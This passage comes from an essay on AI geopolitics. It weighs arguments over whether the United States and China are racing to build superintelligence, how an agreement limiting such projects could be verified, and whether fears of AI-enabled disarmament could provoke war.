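Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakened by their assumption that each country is a single rational actor that wants to survive. A president or party leader who expected to control the superintelligence might not mind the concentration of power, and an overconfident government might think it could easily control the system. For such leaders, winning alone could be worth more than 10.

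A government could also understand the risks and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system. To change its mind, it would need evidence that the chance that China would build superintelligence was below 10%.

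Satellites could provide some of that evidence by spotting the very large data centres that a superintelligence project would probably need. Katzke and Futerman would also use outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. They rely on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets these conditions, although AI in general does not.

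Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful, and their chapter for Kreps and colleagues puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are deeply mixed and often identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI easier to recognise. Their conclusion covers AI in general, so it does not rule out an agreement limited to superintelligence. But companies that want to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and programming tools, so an inspector might struggle to tell when a project had broken such an agreement.

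Inspections would also get harder with time. Even if algorithms improved only at the pace Aschenbrenner estimates for human researchers, a laboratory could get the same result with a tenth as many chips after two years, so an agreement that limited the size of data centres would have to keep lowering the limit. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make secret projects harder to detect.

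### Whether the essays helped to create the race

Futerman had also criticised Aschenbrenner in 2024 for encouraging the race that he claimed only to predict. He relied on securitisation theory, which examines how people come to see an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extreme measures. For example, a government might well bomb a foreign missile launcher that had killed five of its citizens, but would be unlikely to bomb a foreign power station whose pollution killed ten a year, because people see only the missile strike as an attack on their country.

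Futerman took his historical evidence from the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how governments responded to dangers to all humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Governments tended to respond badly when they saw the danger as a contest between nations. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". He feared that if the US government adopted this view, it would spend more on AI and China would do the same.

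He also doubted that the United States would ever use its lead to take more time on safety, because a government that had spent heavily on a race for national survival would find it hard to slow down, even if it was far ahead. For example, the United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed.

One reader accepted most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts but thought that his talk of insiders and inevitable outcomes seemed intended to make the story come true. Another replied that Aschenbrenner was making factual claims, and that critics should show why they were wrong. That is a reasonable demand, since a warning can make a race more likely and still be correct. But Aschenbrenner was predicting how governments would behave, and his predictions could influence that behavior if government advisers read them.

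In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The recommendation is consistent with Futerman's fear but does not show that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that support for a race was growing but had not yet significantly changed American military and industrial policy.

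Evidence that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence was still mixed in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but note that his government let Nvidia sell some powerful H200 chips to China. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

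Futerman may have overestimated how much the race depended on governments. He thought AGI would cost so much that it might take far longer without a national project. But in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues described several attempts to build superintelligence that large corporations were funding. Companies had commercial reasons to race regardless of the US government's views on China.

### Why belief in the claim could be dangerous even if it is false

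James Fearon may be right that even superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, but leaders who believed otherwise might still start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Nobody can count an AI system's capabilities the way satellites count missile silos, and existing tests are often misleading, so two governments could each think they would win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems.

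Even if nobody had built a superintelligence, the belief that the United States could shut down China's forces by hacking could give a Chinese commander a reason to fire. If a worn-out part caused a warning radar to fail during a standoff over Taiwan, he might take the failure for the start of an attack and want to fire before he lost the ability to do so.

Rendall and colleagues also give a reason to think war is less likely. Many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would not attack a rival to prevent something they did not believe in. But such leaders would also ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Warning governments about superintelligence could therefore make officials more careful with their own AI but also more afraid of everyone else's. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, both at home and with other countries, and to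 avoid provoking a race.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps agrees that uncertainty is dangerous but thinks faster development could shorten the period of uncertainty. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks leaders could use AGI, once it existed, to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and so make fewer mistakes.

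Her argument assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power each was using. She concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that revealed its progress could fall behind one that hid it. The problem would be especially bad for hacking. A state that had found a way into its rival's command network could not reveal this without helping the rival to close it, so it would hide the ability that other countries most needed to know about.

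Kreps also expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within ten. A shorter wait would reduce the period of uncertainty that worries her but also leave less time to arrange the openness she relies on. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is itself dangerous. He notes that companies once held some models back for many months before release but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Kreps's proposals for openness do not require faster development, since governments and companies could publish test results and report their computing use at any pace.
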